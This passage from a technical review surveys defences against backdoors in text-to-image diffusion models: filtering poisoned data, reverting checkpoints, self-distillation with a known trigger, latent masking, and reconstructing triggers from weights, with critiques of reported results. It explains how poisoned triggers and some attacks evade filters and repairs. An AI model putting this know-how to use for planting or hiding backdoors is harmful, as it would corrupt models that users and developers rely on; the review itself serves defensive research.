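The substitute data may also be poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned image–text data, cites earlier work showing practical ways to insert altered examples into datasets that consist of web links. Storing copies of the images prevents attackers from swapping them later, but it doesn't remove poison that was already there when the curators collected them. An unrelated attacker's poison probably wouldn't strengthen the backdoor the defender is trying to remove, though it could plant another.

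The available pictures may also be unlike those the model was trained to generate. If someone finetuned a generator of chest X-rays or one illustrator's drawings on a general image collection, its outputs would drift towards ordinary photographs. This might weaken the backdoor, but it would also make the model worse at generating the X-rays or drawings it was trained for.

A defender must know the trigger to use public images as examples of what a triggered prompt should produce. If the trigger is a meaningless character, a photograph captioned "a dog on a beach" is also a correct output for the same caption with the character added. The defender can then imitate finetune reversal with public images, as Zhai and colleagues in effect did. Without the trigger, even the original images permit only clean finetuning, so the trigger can be more useful to a defender than the original images.

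Generated images can sometimes replace real ones entirely. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), a defence against noise triggers, found no significant difference between finetuning on real images and on generated ones. Its method reconstructs the trigger first, so the images are mainly needed to restore normal quality after the repair, which is much easier than showing what the triggered output should have been.

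### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The simplest repair is to go back to a version of the model from before the attack. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a defender who knows the trigger can test them to find the last one that behaves normally. This is the only repair that restores the clean model exactly and requires no images.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint works only if the defender has one from before the attack. If a provider downloaded a model that was already backdoored, the trigger may work in every checkpoint the provider has saved. The provider would have to identify the official model that the attacker started from and download that instead. The uploader's description may name the base model, but a dishonest uploader has no reason to be accurate.

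Going back to an earlier model also discards everything the model has learned since. A provider that still has its finetuning images can repeat the training, but a hobbyist who downloaded a model for the distinctive style somebody else gave it can't replace it with the official base model. Less is lost if the model was finetuned with LoRA, because the user can attach the LoRA weights to a clean base model. Those weights were trained to fit the backdoored model, however, so the user would need to check that the pictures still look right.

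### When the defender holds the poisoned data

Unlike most defenders, a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned images still has the whole training set. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, sets out the usual assumptions: the defender has all the data and controls training but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. The direct remedy is to remove or correct those examples and retrain from a clean starting point.

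If the developer knows a text trigger, searching the captions may be enough to find the poisoned examples. Otherwise, the developer needs a filter. *TraceGuard* ranks the examples by several features and uses how well the rankings agree to decide which examples to remove and how many, so the developer doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. DataElixir, an earlier method, instead tries to repair poisoned images and labels by adding noise to the images and reconstructing them with a diffusion model.

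Filters miss many poisoned images when each one looks plausible by itself. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) hides logos in training images so that a generator learns to draw them without any trigger. The paper reports that filters which score one picture at a time do poorly at detecting such repeated patterns. Showing GPT-4o several pictures at once and asking what they had in common worked better, but the paper describes this as too expensive for a large dataset. A patch backdoor also repeats one pattern across many pictures, so the same approach might find it.

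*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) gives figures for a related problem, the poisoning of preference data, which consists of pairs of images labelled with the one people prefer. One filter, with its threshold set to discard 1 per cent of clean pairs, caught only 6.4 per cent of the poisoned ones. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 100 poisoned, it would remove about 6 poisoned pairs and 99 clean ones. Retraining on the remaining pairs would probably reproduce the problem.

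Some purification methods clean the model's inputs rather than its training data. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted tagging model to record what an input image shows, for example a church and a clock. It then blurs the image to break up any trigger, and a version of Stable Diffusion rebuilds the detail from the blurred image and the recorded content. The backdoored model receives the rebuilt image, and its weights don't change.

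Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on only one generative model, EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution pictures. They measured results by structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. Without a defence, the output for a triggered input had a similarity of 0.86 to the attacker's target, and SemPurify reduced this to 0.20. Unrelated images also share some structure, so it is hard to tell whether 0.20 means complete success without a clean model's score for comparison. SemPurify also made the outputs for ordinary inputs worse, lowering their similarity to the correct picture from 0.89 to 0.78. DataElixir, also run on the inputs, suppressed the target about as well (0.21) but lowered the similarity of ordinary outputs to 0.61. The test set, Set14, has only 14 images.

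This approach doesn't apply to most backdoors in text-to-image models, because the trigger is in the prompt and there is no input image to clean. It might help against a trigger in a ControlNet guiding image, though Yu and colleagues did not test that. Running SemPurify over a poisoned training set would be a doubtful substitute for filtering. SemPurify is designed to preserve an image's content, so if the attacker paired a triggered caption about a dog with a picture of a cat, the cleaned picture would still show a cat. Cleaning a large training set would also be slow. At the reported 0.51 seconds per image, one GPU would need 85 minutes for 10,000 pictures but more than five years for the 325 million DataComp images that Oh and colleagues captioned.

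### What each resource permits

Most defenders have neither the training set nor a clean checkpoint, so the repair depends on what else they have. A customer without the weights can report a suspicious prompt or stop using the service, but cannot repair the model. The options below assume access to the weights, and a defender who has the resources for several of them can combine them.

| What the defender has | What it permits | Main difficulty |
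|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Trigger inversion, followed by training against the reconstructed trigger | Developed mainly for noise triggers |
| A known text trigger | Self-distillation, concept editing, or finetuning on public images with the trigger added to the captions | Someone has to discover the trigger first |
| One suspicious prompt | Finding the trigger within the prompt, then concept editing | Editing the wrong word damages normal use |
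| A few clean prompts | No repair alone, but a standard for normal behaviour and a test for damage | They don't activate the backdoor |
| Another model and a suspicious prompt | Training towards the reference model's images | The other model may draw differently or have a backdoor too |
| A checkpoint from before the attack | Going back to it | Loses all later training |
| The poisoned training set | Filtering and retraining | Filters miss plausible examples, and retraining is expensive |
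| The original images and the trigger | Finetune reversal | Defenders rarely have the images |

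## Using the backdoored model's own clean behaviour as the reference

A backdoored model can often supply the missing reference itself, because it still responds correctly to ordinary prompts. Suppose the trigger is a meaningless word in front of "a castle on a hill". The defender deletes the word, runs the same model on the rest of the prompt and gets a castle without the attacker's patch. The triggered prompt should have produced this image, so the defender can train the model to produce it with or without the trigger. This method, called self-distillation, requires knowing the trigger, but it doesn't require original images, a clean copy of the weights or knowledge of the attacker's target.

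Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues turned the idea into a repair that they call SKD-CAG (Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance). The repair should make the backdoored model $f_{\theta'}$ give the same output for the triggered prompt $s \oplus \rho$ as for the clean prompt $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(s \oplus \rho),\, f_{\theta'}(s)\big) \approx 0$$

The clean model $f_\theta$ is missing from this condition, so meeting it does not guarantee clean pictures. Write $f_{\theta''}$ for the repaired model, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be a true distance, such as the root of the mean squared error. Then

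$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta''}(s \oplus \rho), f_\theta(s)\big) \le \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta''}(s \oplus \rho), f_{\theta'}(s)\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(s), f_\theta(s)\big)$$

Training shrinks the first term on the right but cannot reduce the last, which is the harm the attack did to ordinary prompts. A careful attacker keeps this harm small, but *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) describes text-encoder attacks whose effects spread beyond triggered prompts. Self-distillation would copy those effects into the repaired model.

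Deleting the trigger must also leave a prompt that describes the same picture. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues argue that triggers usually have nothing to do with the rest of the prompt. That holds for some of the triggers in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), such as an invisible zero-width space and the sentence "I like this photo." It doesn't hold for two others, "beautiful cat" and "cool car". Deleting the trigger from "a beautiful cat on a sofa" removes the cat, so the defender would have to write "a cat on a sofa" instead and check that the new wording doesn't activate the backdoor too.

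### Earlier uses of the same idea

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) applied a related method to image classifiers. A suspicious model, the teacher, makes predictions on clean images, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. None of these images contain the trigger, so the student has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. This can only work if the student starts out different from the teacher, because an exact copy would already match every prediction, learn nothing and keep the backdoor. SKD-CAG's student does start as a copy, so it has to be trained with the trigger present.

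The closest forerunner for image generators is a method for removing unwanted concepts. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had the user name a concept to remove and a broader "anchor" to put in its place, for example "Grumpy Cat" and "cat". If $c^*$ is a prompt with the concept and $c$ the same prompt with the anchor, their loss is, apart from a weight for each step,

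$$\lVert \text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) \rVert$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the software treats the anchor's prediction as fixed when it calculates the weight updates. This method can repair backdoors if $c^*$ is the triggered prompt and $c$ is the clean prompt.

Kumari and colleagues also tried something more obvious. They generated pictures with the anchor prompt and finetuned the model on them in the ordinary way, paired with the concept's prompt. A defender could do the same with pictures from clean prompts, as a home-made version of finetune reversal. In their tests, matching predictions converged faster and did less harm to related concepts. The ordinary training loss suggests why. If $\bar\epsilon$ is the average of all the noise samples that could have produced a given noisy image for a given prompt, then

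$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \bar\epsilon \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2$$

No network can reduce the first term on the right, because it comes from the random draw of the noise. The teacher's prediction is already an estimate of $\bar\epsilon$, so a student that learns from it avoids most of this randomness at each step. The same argument applies to training on real photographs, and it may be one reason self-distillation can perform about as well as finetuning on the original images.

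### One training step of SKD-CAG

In SKD-CAG, the poisoned model is the teacher when it receives the clean prompt and the student when it receives the triggered one. A training step has four parts:

1. The teacher receives a noisy latent and the clean prompt. The defender records its noise prediction and its cross-attention maps.
2. The student receives the same latent and the prompt with the trigger, and the defender records the same things.
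3. Two losses measure how far the student's noise prediction and attention maps are from the teacher's.
4. The training program changes the student's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

A defender can make the noisy latent by adding noise to pictures the model generated itself, as Kumari and colleagues did, so no photograph is needed.

The noise-prediction loss is a mean squared error over the latent's width $W$, height $H$ and channels $C$:

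$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(P_t(i,j,k) - P_s(i,j,k)\big)^2$$

Here $P_t$ is the teacher's prediction and $P_s$ is the student's. For a 512-by-512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the latent is 64 by 64 with 4 channels, so the loss compares 16,384 pairs of numbers.

The cross-attention loss does the same for the maps, where $M^n$ is the map of the $n$-th of $N$ tokens and $W$ and $H$ are now the size of the map:

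$$\mathcal{L}_{attn} = \frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n,i,j}\big(M^n_t(i,j) - M^n_s(i,j)\big)^2$$

The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{pred} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{attn}$$

and $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the best results.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues train only the U-Net, because the attack they study, BadT2I, puts its backdoor there. This would work poorly against a Rickrolling backdoor, which makes the text encoder turn a triggered prompt into the vectors of some other prompt. The U-Net then receives the same input whichever of the two prompts the user typed, so retraining it to correct the images for the triggered prompt would also damage those for the other. The defender would do better to apply the same principle to the encoder, training it to encode the triggered prompt as it encodes the clean one.

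### Keeping ordinary prompts intact

Neither loss measures what the student does with ordinary prompts, so ordinary pictures can change during the repair. In the two-weight model, a frozen teacher leads to the same damage as finetuning on triggered examples alone. A teacher that changes along with the student, with its output held fixed only within each step, does more damage. The ordinary and triggered prompts both end up giving −4, and the loss is zero because the two outputs agree. The remedy is to freeze the teacher, as Elijah does for noise triggers, and add a term that penalises changes on ordinary prompts. A large network has more ways to avoid the problem, but the remedy is simple enough to use anyway. Kumari and colleagues use the standard training loss on pictures of the anchor for a similar purpose.

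Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use both safeguards on models that write text by filling in masked words. Using 512 clean prompts without correct answers, they cut the average attack success rate from 95 to 1 per cent, while the average quality rating on ordinary prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. They also checked whether clean inputs activate the backdoor, and found that the poisoned models almost never produced the target without the trigger. The exception was one model that gave harmful answers to 18 per cent of the clean prompts, which the researchers attribute to its ordinary tendency to comply with harmful requests.

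Removing the trigger from the teacher's input is essential. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* describes a repair for models that answer questions about pictures. The poisoned model rewrites its own training answers while the most influential parts of each image are masked. When the researchers left out the masking, the triggers stayed in the images and the model repeated the attacker's answers. After the model was finetuned on those answers, the attack still succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time.

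### A map for words the teacher never receives

The cross-attention loss needs a teacher map for every token in the student's prompt. The trigger's tokens have none, because the defender removed them before running the teacher. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- **Gaussian noise.** The target is a random map, which scatters the trigger's attention over the whole picture and stops it from concentrating on one region.
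- **A black image.** The target is zero everywhere, so the trigger should receive no attention at all.
- **Random words.** The defender inserts random words into the clean prompt in place of the trigger and uses their maps.

The black image is a better target for the trigger than noise because the attention weights at each position add up to 1, and the teacher's tokens already account for all of that. A student can match all the teacher's maps exactly only if the trigger gets zero weight. A noise target requires the trigger to get some weight, which has to come from other tokens. The effect may be small in practice, because Stable Diffusion pads short prompts with filler tokens, which can lose weight without harming the words that matter.

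Attention alone does not remove the backdoor. On the patch backdoor, the researchers varied $\alpha$ and counted clean pictures:

| $\alpha$ (weight of the attention loss) | Triggered prompts with a clean picture |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 1 | 0% |

At $\alpha = 1$ the noise-prediction loss drops out and the patch survives in every picture. This may be because a cross-attention map depends only on the queries and keys, while the value vectors and the rest of the network determine what the attention adds to the picture. The text encoder also mixes information from neighbouring words, so the vector for "castle" can carry a trace of the trigger in front of it. A student could therefore reproduce the teacher's maps and still draw the patch.

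The differences among the other three settings are less informative. The researchers report a sample of 50 prompts, but 97 per cent of 50 is 48.5, so the count must have been different. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ also does not give the two losses equal influence. Noise predictions have values around 1, whereas attention values average 0.013 because Stable Diffusion v1.4 divides each position's attention among 77 token slots. The best $\alpha$ for this model may be a poor choice for one whose attention maps have a different scale.

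In another variation, the researchers multiplied the attention loss by $t/T$ to give more weight to the noisiest steps, which determine the picture's layout. The sample pictures looked slightly better, but some of the backdoor's effect remained.

### Removal of a patch and a style

The main comparison uses the same backdoors (patch and style, in Stable Diffusion v1.4) and the same measures as the test of finetune reversal. All self-distillation variants trained for 75 epochs.

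| Repair | Patch: clean pictures | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: clean pictures | Style: CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
| Self-distillation alone | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| With Gaussian-noise target | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| With black-image target | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| With random-word target | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |

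Finetune reversal scored 97 per cent on the patch and 81 per cent on the style. Self-distillation alone did as well on the patch without any of the original images, so the model's own output was an adequate substitute for them in this test. For a defender, this matters more than the differences between the attention targets.

The attention maps seem to help mainly with keeping the picture close to the one the model drew before the poisoning, which the removal score does not measure. Self-distillation alone removed the patch, but the picture still differed noticeably from the earlier one. With the noise target, the researchers found the two pictures much closer. Their evidence is a handful of examples, and CLIP-IQA doesn't reflect the improvement, since the noise target scored slightly lower than self-distillation alone on the patch. A defender could measure the effect without clean data by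 generating each picture twice from the same starting noise, with the trigger in the repaired model and without it in the backdoored one, and computing the difference.

Random words reduced the patch score from 97 to 45. A random word such as "bicycle" normally draws attention to part of the picture, so the attention loss trains the student to give the trigger its own region, while the noise-prediction loss trains it to draw the picture as if the trigger were absent. This conflict may explain the lower score, but nobody has tested this.

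The noise target scored highest on the patch backdoor, and the black image scored highest on the style backdoor. The researchers argue that scattering attention breaks up a local effect, but an effect on the whole image fades only if the trigger receives less attention overall. This mechanism is plausible, but the scores are too close to confirm it.

### How much 100 prompts can show

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if two repairs were equally good. For 97 against 100, there are three failures in all, and if each were equally likely to come from either repair, all three would come from the same one about a quarter of the time.

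| Comparison | Failures | Chance of such a gap between equal repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: finetune reversal and noise target | 3 and 0 | 25% |
| Style: finetune reversal and black-image target | 19 and 7 | 2% |
| Style: finetune reversal and self-distillation alone | 19 and 10 | 11% |
| Style: noise target and black-image target | 15 and 7 | 11% |

The gap on the patch could easily be due to chance. The black-image target's lead on the style is less certain than the 2 per cent figure suggests, because this target was the best of four variants, and the best of several tends to look better than it is. A simple correction multiplies the 2 per cent by four, giving 8 per cent, which is much weaker evidence. These calculations also account only for chance variation in the prompts. A second training run from a different random start could shift every score by a few points.

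The comparison leaves out the object swaps that Zhai and colleagues also produced with BadT2I. Self-distillation should in principle handle them the same way, since the teacher generates the right object when the trigger is absent.

### Why concept erasure did badly

The concept-erasure baseline is a method called ESD, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They designed it to remove things like nudity or an artist's style when the user can supply only a name. A frozen copy of the model makes one noise prediction with the concept $c$ in the prompt and another with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The method then trains a second copy to respond to the concept with

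$$\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracket is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture, and the minus sign pushes the picture the opposite way.

*CRCE* (2025) describes ESD as a self-distillation method because the training signal comes from the model itself. ESD differs from SKD-CAG in the student's target. Suppose the castle shifts the noise prediction by $\Delta_s$, the trigger shifts it by $\Delta_\rho$, and the shifts roughly add. The correct prediction for the triggered castle prompt is then $\epsilon_\varnothing + \Delta_s$, which is roughly what a teacher given the clean prompt predicts. If the defender enters the whole triggered prompt as the concept, ESD trains towards $\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta(\Delta_s + \Delta_\rho)$, which suppresses the castle along with the patch. If the defender enters only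 the trigger, the student learns $\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\Delta_\rho$ where $\epsilon_\varnothing$ would be correct, and its training includes no example of a castle after the trigger.

The pictures in the comparison fit this account. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that erasure affected the whole image and left it blurred. The share of clean pictures stayed low with more training, at 9 per cent after 200 epochs, 20 per cent after 400 and 13 per cent after 600. *All but One* (2023) had already reported that ESD tends to turn an erased concept into something unrelated and to disturb other concepts. The higher score of 59 per cent on the style backdoor is less surprising, since Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD partly to remove styles.

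ESD is thus a weak baseline for SKD-CAG. Kumari and colleagues' method, with the clean prompt as the anchor, would have come much closer to SKD-CAG's results, and ESD's low scores are little evidence of how well concept removal works in general.

### Correcting the latents instead of the predictions

In *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, the same five researchers (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) use the model's clean behaviour in another way. They look for the parts of the latent that the trigger has changed and replace them with clean ones. The defender again needs the weights and the trigger.

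The method first runs the model on many prompts with and without the trigger and averages the latents in each group. The difference between the averages, $h_t = \mu_p - \mu_c$, represents the trigger's typical effect, and its size at each position gives a map of where the trigger acts. For a new picture, the method measures how closely each part of the latent resembles that map. Parts above a threshold form a primary mask $m_p$. A blurred version of the same measurements, with its own threshold, gives a wider secondary mask $m_s$ for weaker traces around the edges. After smoothing both masks, the method mixes the triggered latent $h_p$ with the clean latent $h_c$:

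$$h_{final} = h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s) + \alpha\,h_c\,m_p + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,h_c\,m_s$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the replacement. A slight blur then hides the seams.

The weights in this formula do not always add up to 1, so as written it is not an average. With $\alpha = 1$, a position inside both masks receives 1.5 times the clean latent. A position inside only the secondary mask receives half the clean latent and none of the triggered one, although Jha and colleagues describe an even gentler mixture of the two there. The software presumably rescales the result somewhere, but anyone implementing the method from the formula alone should check this first.

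On the patch backdoor, all of the more than 100 test pictures came out clean, with a CLIP-IQA score of 0.7023. That score lies between SKD-CAG's scores with the noise and black-image targets. The baseline figures are identical to those in the SKD-CAG comparison, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm each other. The abstract gives the 100 per cent figure alongside both patch and style backdoors, but it applies only to the patch. For the style backdoor, Jha and colleagues report partial mitigation and give no score. A style changes the entire picture, so a mask can't isolate an affected region. SKD-CAG doesn't need to locate the damage, and it removed the style from up to 93 per cent of the pictures.

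A more basic difference is that Jha and colleagues give no training loss. They describe a correction to the latents during generation, which appears to need the clean latent for the same prompt. To get that latent, the defender has to run the prompt without the trigger, which already produces a clean image. A defender who can do this for every prompt could just delete the trigger and would not need the masks. The method would be useful only if the defender trained the model on the corrected latents.

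Deleting the trigger from each prompt is a reasonable defence for a hosted service, where every prompt passes through the operator's software, but it does not protect people who download the weights. Gandikota and colleagues make the same point about the safety filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion, which users could easily switch off. SKD-CAG changes the weights, so a defender can share the repaired model.

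### Knowing the trigger

The main objection to self-distillation is that the defender must know the trigger, which the attacker has good reason to hide. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues reply that knowing part of the trigger is often enough, and that a defender can reasonably expect to know part of it in most practical cases. To support this, they planted a patch backdoor with the trigger "New Trigger" and repaired it with SKD-CAG's noise target, giving the method only one of the two words.

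| Part of the trigger used in the repair | Clean pictures | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| "New Trigger" | 100% | 0.6891 |
| "New" | 99% | 0.7045 |
| "Trigger" | 95% | 0.6961 |

Even the drop to 95 per cent could be chance, with a probability of about 6 per cent. The result is encouraging for a defender who has identified a suspicious word but not the whole phrase. However, it covers only one phrase and one patch, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what each word did before the repair. If "New" alone already produced the patch, it was effectively a trigger itself, so the success is unsurprising. If it did not, the teacher and student would have agreed almost completely from the start, so it is unclear what the training corrected.

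Repairing with part of a phrase also has a drawback that the test doesn't measure. "New" is an ordinary word, and the repair trains the model to draw the same picture whether or not the prompt contains it. A prompt for a street in New York might then produce a picture of a street in York, with an equally high CLIP-IQA score.

Some triggers are single characters, such as the zero-width space used with BadT2I and the Cyrillic "o" used with Rickrolling, so a defender knows either the whole trigger or none of it. Odd characters are easy to find once somebody suspects a prompt, because a program can list every character code in it. Getting hold of a suspicious prompt is harder. If a prompt produces a strange picture, a defender can leave out each word in turn and see when the picture returns to normal. A trigger phrase made of common words takes more work to find than a single odd character, but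 the search is still finite.

The objection is strongest for backdoors triggered by a prompt's meaning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents an attack that many differently worded prompts can activate as long as they express the same idea. The defender has no fixed phrase to delete, and a prompt without the idea describes a different picture, so there is no clean version of the prompt to give the teacher.

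Kumari and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tried to stop a model from reproducing memorised training images, because many paraphrases of the original prompt still produced the same image. They generated more paraphrases, counted how often each one produced the memorised image, and used the ten that produced it least often as anchors. A defender could use the same method to find a paraphrase that falls just outside the range of a semantic trigger, but would need to recognise the attacker's target when it appears. Nobody has yet tried this on a backdoor with a semantic trigger.

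## Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

Self-distillation requires a known trigger, but if the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, a defender can recover a working one from the backdoored model's weights. The network learned a particular response to the trigger, so the defender can search for a pattern that produces this response. This search, called trigger inversion, requires no clean images, suspicious input or knowledge of the target. The pattern it finds often looks different from the attacker's, but it can still activate the backdoor, which is enough for a repair.

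An and colleagues published Elijah, the first method of this kind for diffusion models. It reconstructs the trigger, uses the result to decide whether the model has a backdoor, and then removes the backdoor with further training.

### The trace a trigger leaves

BadDiffusion shows where the information comes from. During the attacker's training, the noisy version of the target image $x_0$ at step $t$ also contains part of the trigger $r$:

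$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r$$

At the last step, $T$, this is noise plus almost the whole trigger. At the first step the trigger has disappeared. Generation runs backwards from $T$, so the network has to remove a little of the trigger at every step. The software subtracts a scaled copy of the network's noise estimate, which means that the estimate must contain some of the trigger as well as the noise. Working this through the generation formula gives an estimate of $\epsilon + \lambda_t r$, where

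$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

In the standard noise schedule, $\alpha_T$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost 0, so $\lambda_T$ is about 0.5. The noise $\epsilon$ averages zero, so if a defender averages the network's estimate over many noise samples, the trigger remains at about half strength.

An and colleagues assume more generally that the shift a backdoored network carries from step to step stays proportional to the trigger. They look for a pattern $\tau$ with this property by minimising

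$$\text{Loss}_\tau = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert$$

where $M$ is the network's noise estimate. The property should hold at every step, but they use only step $T$, because there the defender knows what clean inputs look like (plain Gaussian noise) and doesn't have to run the model to get them. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models.

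### The search in one dimension

Suppose the starting noise is a single number and the trigger adds 1 to it. At step $T$ a clean network should treat its whole input as noise, so if the noise shifts by $\tau$, the average estimate also shifts by about $\tau$. A backdoored network might do the same for small shifts but return 0.5 for a shift of 1. With invented values and $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are:

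| Candidate $\tau$ | Clean network: average estimate | Clean network: loss | Backdoored network: average estimate | Backdoored network: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

Both networks have zero loss at $\tau = 0$, because ordinary noise already averages zero, but only the backdoored network also has zero loss at the real trigger. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so in the backdoored network it reaches the trigger if it starts above 0.4 and ends at $\tau = 0$ if it starts below.

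The algorithm in the appendix to the Elijah paper has no penalty for a zero trigger. It starts each pixel of $\tau$ at a random value between 0 and 1, then makes a fixed number of updates (100 for the basic models). In the toy example, such a start would find the trigger 60 per cent of the time. A real pattern has many more values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072, which gives a random start a length of about 32, far from zero. This makes a collapse to zero less likely but doesn't rule it out, because 100 updates at An and colleagues' step size of 0.1 are enough to bring every pixel back to zero.

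A result of zero is correct for a clean model, but for a backdoored model it would mean that the inversion missed the backdoor. An and colleagues ran the inversion once per model, but a cautious defender could repeat it from several random starts.

### Deciding whether there is a backdoor

The inversion returns some pattern for every model, clean or not, so the defender has to test it. In Elijah, the defender adds the pattern to 16 samples of noise and generates 16 pictures. If the target is a fixed image, the pictures from a backdoored model are nearly identical. An and colleagues measure this with a uniformity score, the average distance between all pairs of pictures:

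$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Despite the name, a low score means the pictures are alike. A second measure, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for a smooth picture such as a pink hat and high for speckle, which a clean model tends to produce from noise unlike any in its training.

The defender then needs a boundary between normal and suspicious scores. A classifier trained on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack was 98 to 100 per cent accurate in every group of models. When An and colleagues used only clean models, they set a threshold that flags 5 per cent of them, and accuracy was 92 to 100 per cent. Elijah can therefore detect backdoors without images, but it needs a collection of other models that the defender trusts. The threshold would also produce many false alarms if backdoors were rare.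 If one downloadable model in a thousand had a backdoor, about 50 clean models would be flagged for each backdoored one.

### Training the backdoor away

The repair applies self-distillation to the noise. The defender makes a frozen copy of the backdoored model, $M_f$, and trains the original, $M_\theta$, with three losses added together:

- **Triggered noise.** $\mathbb{E}\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau) - M_f(\epsilon)\rVert$ trains the model to respond to noise with the trigger as the frozen copy responds to the same noise without it.
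- **Clean noise.** $\mathbb{E}\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon) - M_f(\epsilon)\rVert$ keeps the response to ordinary noise where it was.
- **Clean images.** The usual diffusion training loss, at all steps, preserves the quality of the pictures.

Training with only the losses on triggered and clean noise disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran the inversion again on the repaired model, they found a second trigger that still produced the target. Both losses act only at step $T$ and only on one pattern. The remaining steps can still turn a suitable shift into the target image, and with thousands of pixel values, many other patterns could supply such a shift. In the one-dimensional example, this repair would correct the response at exactly 1 but might leave a usable response at 1.2. An and colleagues considered training for longer, but many more updates could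 have damaged ordinary pictures, so they added the loss on clean images. Finding the second trigger also suggests that it is useful to repeat the inversion after any repair to check for others.

The clean images can come from the backdoored model itself, because it still makes good pictures from ordinary noise. An and colleagues compared repair using these images with repair using an equal number of real ones, 10 per cent of the training set. The attack success rate curves coincided, and the FID curves were similar. Finetuning on the real images alone had left the backdoor intact, so the inverted trigger is what removes it, and the images only protect quality, which self-generated ones do well enough. Any flaw that the attack introduced into ordinary pictures would survive, as it does in self-distillation generally.

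The tests covered 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, with backdoors from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. On average, the repair reduced the attack success rate by 99 per cent and raised FID by 3 per cent. But FID fell by 31 per cent in one of the seven groups, latent diffusion models with VillanDiffusion backdoors, and rose by an average of about 8.5 per cent in the other six. In separate tests, neither the size of the trigger (from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels) nor the share of poisoned training data (from 5 to 90 per cent) affected the removal. Most of the models generate 32-by-32-pixel pictures like the photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, and the others generate faces.

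### Inversion without a guessed proportion

Elijah's weak point is that it fixes $\lambda$ at 0.5. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a compromise between the correct values for two attacks, 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. But *TERD*'s own formula for BadDiffusion gives about 0.5 with the standard noise schedule, so Elijah's choice looks right for that attack. It is wrong for TrojDiff, whose network learns to predict only the noise.

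TERD avoids the choice by comparing two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, with the same candidate trigger added to both. A backdoored network's estimate for each should be that sample's noise plus some multiple of the trigger. Subtracting the noise leaves the same remainder in both cases, whatever the multiple is. The loss is therefore

$$\big\lVert [F(x_t(\epsilon_1,r)) - \epsilon_1] - [F(x_t(\epsilon_2,r)) - \epsilon_2] \big\rVert - \mu\lVert r\rVert$$

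where $F$ is the network and $\mu$ is a small weight. The last term rewards longer triggers, so TERD has the explicit guard against a zero trigger that Elijah lacks.

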